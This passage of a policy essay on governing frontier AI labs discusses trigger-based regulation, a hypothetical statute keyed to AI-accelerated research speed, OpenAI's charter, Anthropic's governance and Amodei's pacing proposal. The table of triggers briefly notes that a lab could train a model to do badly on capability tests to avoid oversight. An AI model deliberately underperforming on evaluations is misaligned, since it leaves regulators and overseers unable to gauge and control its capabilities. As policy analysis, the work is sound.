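The claim about treaties is strong when cheating is hard to detect and brings a quick advantage, as the failure of the 1946 talks suggests. The claim that a lead can be kept is weaker. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That figure covers only public models, so it is weak evidence about a lead built on secret research. Still, a leader that gives up safety rules to stay ahead might gain an advantage that lasts only months.

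Aschenbrenner's historical example also needs care. He says the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to stop the weapons from spreading, by offering help with peaceful uses. But the main non-proliferation treaty dates from 1968, almost two decades after the American monopoly ended, and Washington drafted it with Moscow. While the United States alone had the bomb, it did not persuade the Soviet Union or Britain, its closest ally, to do without one.

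His plan depends most of all on the leading democracy staying a democracy. He warns that a ruler with superintelligence could replace police and soldiers with machines that never disobey, and that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power. An American president would face the same temptation.

### When the state controls the lab

The usual remedies for a dominant company can make a dominant state stronger. Licensing gives officials a say over the best model, inspections let them learn how it works, and public ownership may give them the model itself. Although these measures restrain the lab, to a foreign government they look like a powerful company merging with the state's military.

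In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the US government build data centres, train its own models and hire experts, while regulating private AI companies much like utilities. They argue that this would make the country safer than relying on a few unregulated companies, partly because officials who could build AI would be better at judging what contractors sold them. The plan is a good way to reduce a government's dependence on one lab, but a government with its own experts, chips and models would also be freer to act without anyone else's cooperation.

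The remaining restraints are constitutional, such as elections, courts, and a legislature that controls spending. The McMahon Act, which ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, was also an attempt to place the bomb under such restraints. It put atomic energy under five civilian commissioners instead of the armed forces and set up a joint committee of Congress to oversee them. American scientists fought hard for civilian control, and Zaidi and Dafoe think this left them less time to work on international control.

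Constitutions also rely on people who can refuse illegal orders. A president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers, police and officials to go along. If AI did their jobs, the AI would have to be built to refuse. The law could require developers to train government models to reject illegal orders, and require more than one branch of government to approve any change to that training. Congress and the courts could have their own technical staff check compliance, with access to records of what the models had done. None of this would be easy to enforce against a president who already controlled the only copy of the best model.

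Even good constitutional limits protect a country's citizens more than its neighbours. In late 1950, during the Korean War, Truman told reporters that use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration. Attlee flew to Washington to ask for a promise that the United States would consult Britain first. Britain had held a right of consent in 1943, but Attlee got only a statement that Truman hoped never to use the bomb and wished to keep him informed.

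## Which constraints must be in place before the lead opens?

Britain got its right of consent over the atomic bomb while the Americans still wanted its help, and lost it within three years of the war's end. A lab or state will accept limits more readily before it takes the lead than after, but those limits must still hold once it wants to escape them. Acting early is also risky, because nobody yet knows which lab will pull ahead, or whether any will, and a bad rule could do harm in the meantime.

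### Regulate now or wait

Narechania and Sitaraman want rules soon. They argue that waiting gives AI companies time to entrench themselves politically as well as economically, which makes weak regulation, or none, more likely. They also expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust suits brought afterwards. Goldstein and Salib think that even if AI is a natural monopoly, the best response might be "nothing, at least for now".

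The two sides make different assumptions about warning. Narechania and Sitaraman's argument hardly depends on it, because they think many of the harms are already identifiable and don't depend on how good the models become. Goldstein and Salib expect followers to keep catching up within months. If followers stopped catching up, a government would presumably see it in the market and still have time to respond.

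They also differ on which mistakes a government could undo. Goldstein and Salib consider a few years of high prices a modest loss, but think a regulator who backed the wrong technical approach could hold back the whole industry. Narechania and Sitaraman fear that a company could become strong enough to block the rule. Early mistakes can also last. Congress created the federal railroad commission in 1887 and abolished it only in 1995, decades after trucks had ended much of the railroads' monopoly.

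The case for early rules depends on how much warning the government would get. Suppose, as an invented example, that early rules would cost $1 trillion in lost innovation, there is a 5% chance that some lab gains an uncontrollable lead, and waiting makes the government 40 percentage points less likely to contain it. Early rules are worth their cost if such a lead would do more than 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.4) = $50 trillion of damage, about half a year of world output. If a long warning meant that waiting made containment only 4 points less likely, the damage would have to exceed $500 trillion.

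Goldstein and Salib's advice is reasonable for price control, since a government can lower prices later. It is much riskier for a lead that could open in months. But they criticize price and quality regulation most sharply. They accept that measures to increase competition fit their analysis, though they doubt that public funding for new labs would achieve much. A rule that did nothing until a lab was far ahead would interfere little with today's competition.

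### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can pass a rule now that takes effect only when some measurement passes a set threshold. The Windfall Clause does this with profits. In a July letter, AI company employees sought something similar for speed, asking the US government for tools to slow AI if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

American bank law has worked this way since 1991. Regulators had often let weak banks stay open in the hope that they would recover, so Congress required them to act as a bank's capital fell through set levels. At the lowest level, regulators generally have 90 days to close the bank or justify another course. This makes delay harder, but it depends on measuring capital accurately. Silicon Valley Bank reported plenty of capital at the end of 2022, partly because the official ratio ignored large losses on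 its bonds, and failed ten weeks later.

A trigger can also be too slow. Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a technology company that passes thresholds for size and users has two months to report it. The European Commission then has 45 working days to decide whether the company is a "gatekeeper", and the company gets six more months to comply. The whole process takes about ten months, which is quick for competition law. In that time, a lab whose research ran ten times as fast as today's would make more than eight years of progress at today's pace.

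### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | What evaluators could measure | How a lab could avoid it | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | Sales and usage | Keep its best model off the market | Little or none for a private lead |
| Capability gap over the next lab | Scores on the same tests, including for unreleased models | Train a model to do badly on the tests, or put off finishing it | Months, if the gap widens steadily |
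| Gap between internal and public models | Scores for both versions | Release the model at a price few can pay | Early evidence of secrecy, but not of a lead |
| Share of research done by AI | Work logs, computing use and the pace of improvement | Credit people with work that AI led | Probably the most for a lead in software |
| Share of world computing capacity | Chip deliveries, buildings and electricity | Rent through partners or abroad | Often years, but it misses better methods |

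Market share is the easiest trigger to use but the least suitable. A 50% threshold would already cover Anthropic, which receives 55% of business spending on model APIs, even though several rivals are close behind in capability. A lab that stopped selling its best model might fall below the threshold just as it became more dangerous.

The gap between the leading lab and the next one is closest to what a government wants to know. To measure it, someone would have to test the secret models of at least two competitors, and both would have to trust that person not to pass anything on. Measuring the gap between one lab's internal and public models requires access to only that lab. But a lab that is far ahead could still sell its newest model, which would make this second gap zero.

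The share of research done by AI could give the earliest warning, but that share depends on what counts as research. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but this doesn't mean that research is eight times as fast. The company estimates that the share of research and development led by Claude grew by roughly four percentage points a month between February and August 2026. At that rate, the share would take almost ten months to go from 50% to 90%, the level at which research might be ten times as fast, though it could easily grow more quickly.

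### From a measurement to a duty

A statute could avoid arguments about who led each piece of work by measuring the result, which is how fast the lab's models improve. Suppose Congress passed this rule:

1. Every lab that spends more than $5 billion a year on AI research must open its records to independent evaluators.
2. Each month the evaluators estimate how fast the lab's models improved over the past six months, as a multiple of the pace in a fixed earlier year.
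3. If the top of the 95% interval passes 3, a federal agency inspects the lab's internal models.
4. If the central estimate passes 3, the lab has 14 days' notice. After that, it must wait 90 days after training a new model before using it to build the next one. The duty continues during any appeal.

The upper end of the interval around METR's October estimate for Anthropic was 2.8, so the company would have narrowly avoided an inspection. If a later estimate were 3.2, with an interval of 2.5 to 4.7, the agency would inspect and the wait would begin. The lab's lawyers would object that the true figure might be only 2.5. If the law required the bottom of the interval to pass 3, the central estimate would have to reach about 3.8 before anything happened, so the standard of proof matters as much as the threshold.

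They would also dispute the method. METR's figure was lower when it included other developers' models, and a lab would prefer that version. The law therefore has to set the method in advance and include a way to replace tests that have become too easy for models.

Averaging makes the estimate steadier but delays it. If the lab's pace jumped from 2 to 4, the six-month average would take three months to reach 3. In those three months the lab would make a year's worth of progress at the baseline pace, and the notice period would add almost two months more. A three-month average would reach the threshold in half the time but would set off more false alarms.

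The other important choice is what happens if the evaluators don't finish. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that requires a federal evaluation before release but gives the evaluator no power to block a release and lets developers go ahead once a deadline passes. An understaffed agency would then restrain nobody. A stricter rule would make the lab wait for the evaluation to finish and would treat a refusal to hand over records as meeting the trigger. That would give the lab a reason to cooperate, but it would also give a slow or hostile agency a lot of power.

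Much of this has to exist before the trigger is met. Evaluators can't measure a speed-up without records from before it began, and they need time to learn how a lab works. The agency needs legal authority that will survive a court challenge, which Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills. A duty to share internal models also has to start early if it is meant to keep rivals from falling far behind. Price control can wait because a regulator can order refunds.

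### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI would judge both how close the rival was and whether its values were good enough. At the end of 2026 it was still competing hard with Anthropic, so it has evidently not acted on the promise. The 2025 restructuring, as OpenAI announced it, gave no rival a right to enforce the promise. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the board, could order the company to comply. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the charity, could try to show that its mission required compliance, but the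 promise is so loosely worded that they would probably struggle.

The promise also wouldn't restrain whoever was ahead. It might prevent a reckless race in the late stages of development, as intended, but the leader would gain OpenAI's researchers and chips and lose its main competitor.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic divided control of the company before selling shares to the public. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of its filing, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They keep that vote even if they give away most of their stock, but lose it if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

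If Anthropic's managers wanted to abandon a safety commitment, the trust could use its board majority to replace them. This power is real, and the trustees who hold it don't gain from a higher share price. But they can act only on what they know, and the company can amend the trust's powers. If the founders and the trustees agreed to race ahead, ordinary shareholders couldn't outvote them.

Outsiders would have a weak legal claim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. If a public benefit corporation is listed, Delaware law lets investors with $2 million of its stock sue over that duty, but courts give directors wide discretion. The arrangement therefore does more to protect Anthropic from impatient investors than to protect the public.

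### Amodei's plan for legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei proposes a law that would bind labs from outside. He rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts:

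- a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use;
- testing by the government or licensed third parties, with power to block releases and internal training;
- evaluators inside the labs with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervisors;
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one;
- capability thresholds that block a model if safety and security haven't kept up.

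Unlike most existing rules, these would apply to a model the lab never sells. The government could enforce them through the courts, and the evaluators might notice a violation while it was happening. Like any law, they would depend on the state still being stronger than the lab.

The waiting period limits how often a lab can use a new model to build the next one. However fast its research became, a lab could do this at most four times a year with a 90-day wait and 26 times with a 14-day wait. At the current pace of about one generation every six months, a 90-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for half the time, and a 14-day wait for about 8% of it. A lab could weaken either wait by making many small improvements and denying that any of them was "significant".

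If every lab waited equally long, a follower three months behind would stay three months behind. But labs would make less progress in three months, so the gap in capability would be smaller.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and might extend both delays. Staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14-day wait. According to Parekh, Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so outsiders can do little if the company drops them.

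The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September, has the same weakness. Its terms include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

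### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a more modest proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would require audits of the leading labs twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

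The draft was a request for comments, so nobody can enforce it. In July, Obernolte and others introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's provisions for independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress for a frontier AI law.

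If Congress passed either bill, federal officials could take an unwilling lab to court. Audits every six months would be too infrequent on their own for a lead that opened in three months. The three-year freeze would last about six model generations at the current pace, and states couldn't fill a gap in the federal law during that time. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Keeping state laws in force would leave more officials able to act if the federal government was too close to the leading lab, though companies would have to follow more than one set of rules.

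### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). People who want regulation have raised a similar worry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to oppose regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

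Amodei acknowledged in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of seeking regulatory capture. The plan's terms partly answer that accusation, since they would exempt small startups and let testers block Anthropic's own training runs. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to volunteer for that, or to also ask for liability.

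The suspicion is still reasonable, because the rules would apply to a follower as soon as it came close enough to threaten the leaders. If compliance cost every frontier lab $200 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.3% of its revenue, while a new lab with $1 billion in revenue would pay 20%. Heavier duties for larger developers, as in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce the disproportionate burden on smaller labs.

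A uniform wait also tends to preserve the current ranking. A government could instead require a longer wait from whichever lab was ahead. That would let the others catch up, but it might put a less careful lab in front. Anthropic would have more to lose from this version while it led, so supporting it would answer the charge of capture better than supporting a uniform wait.
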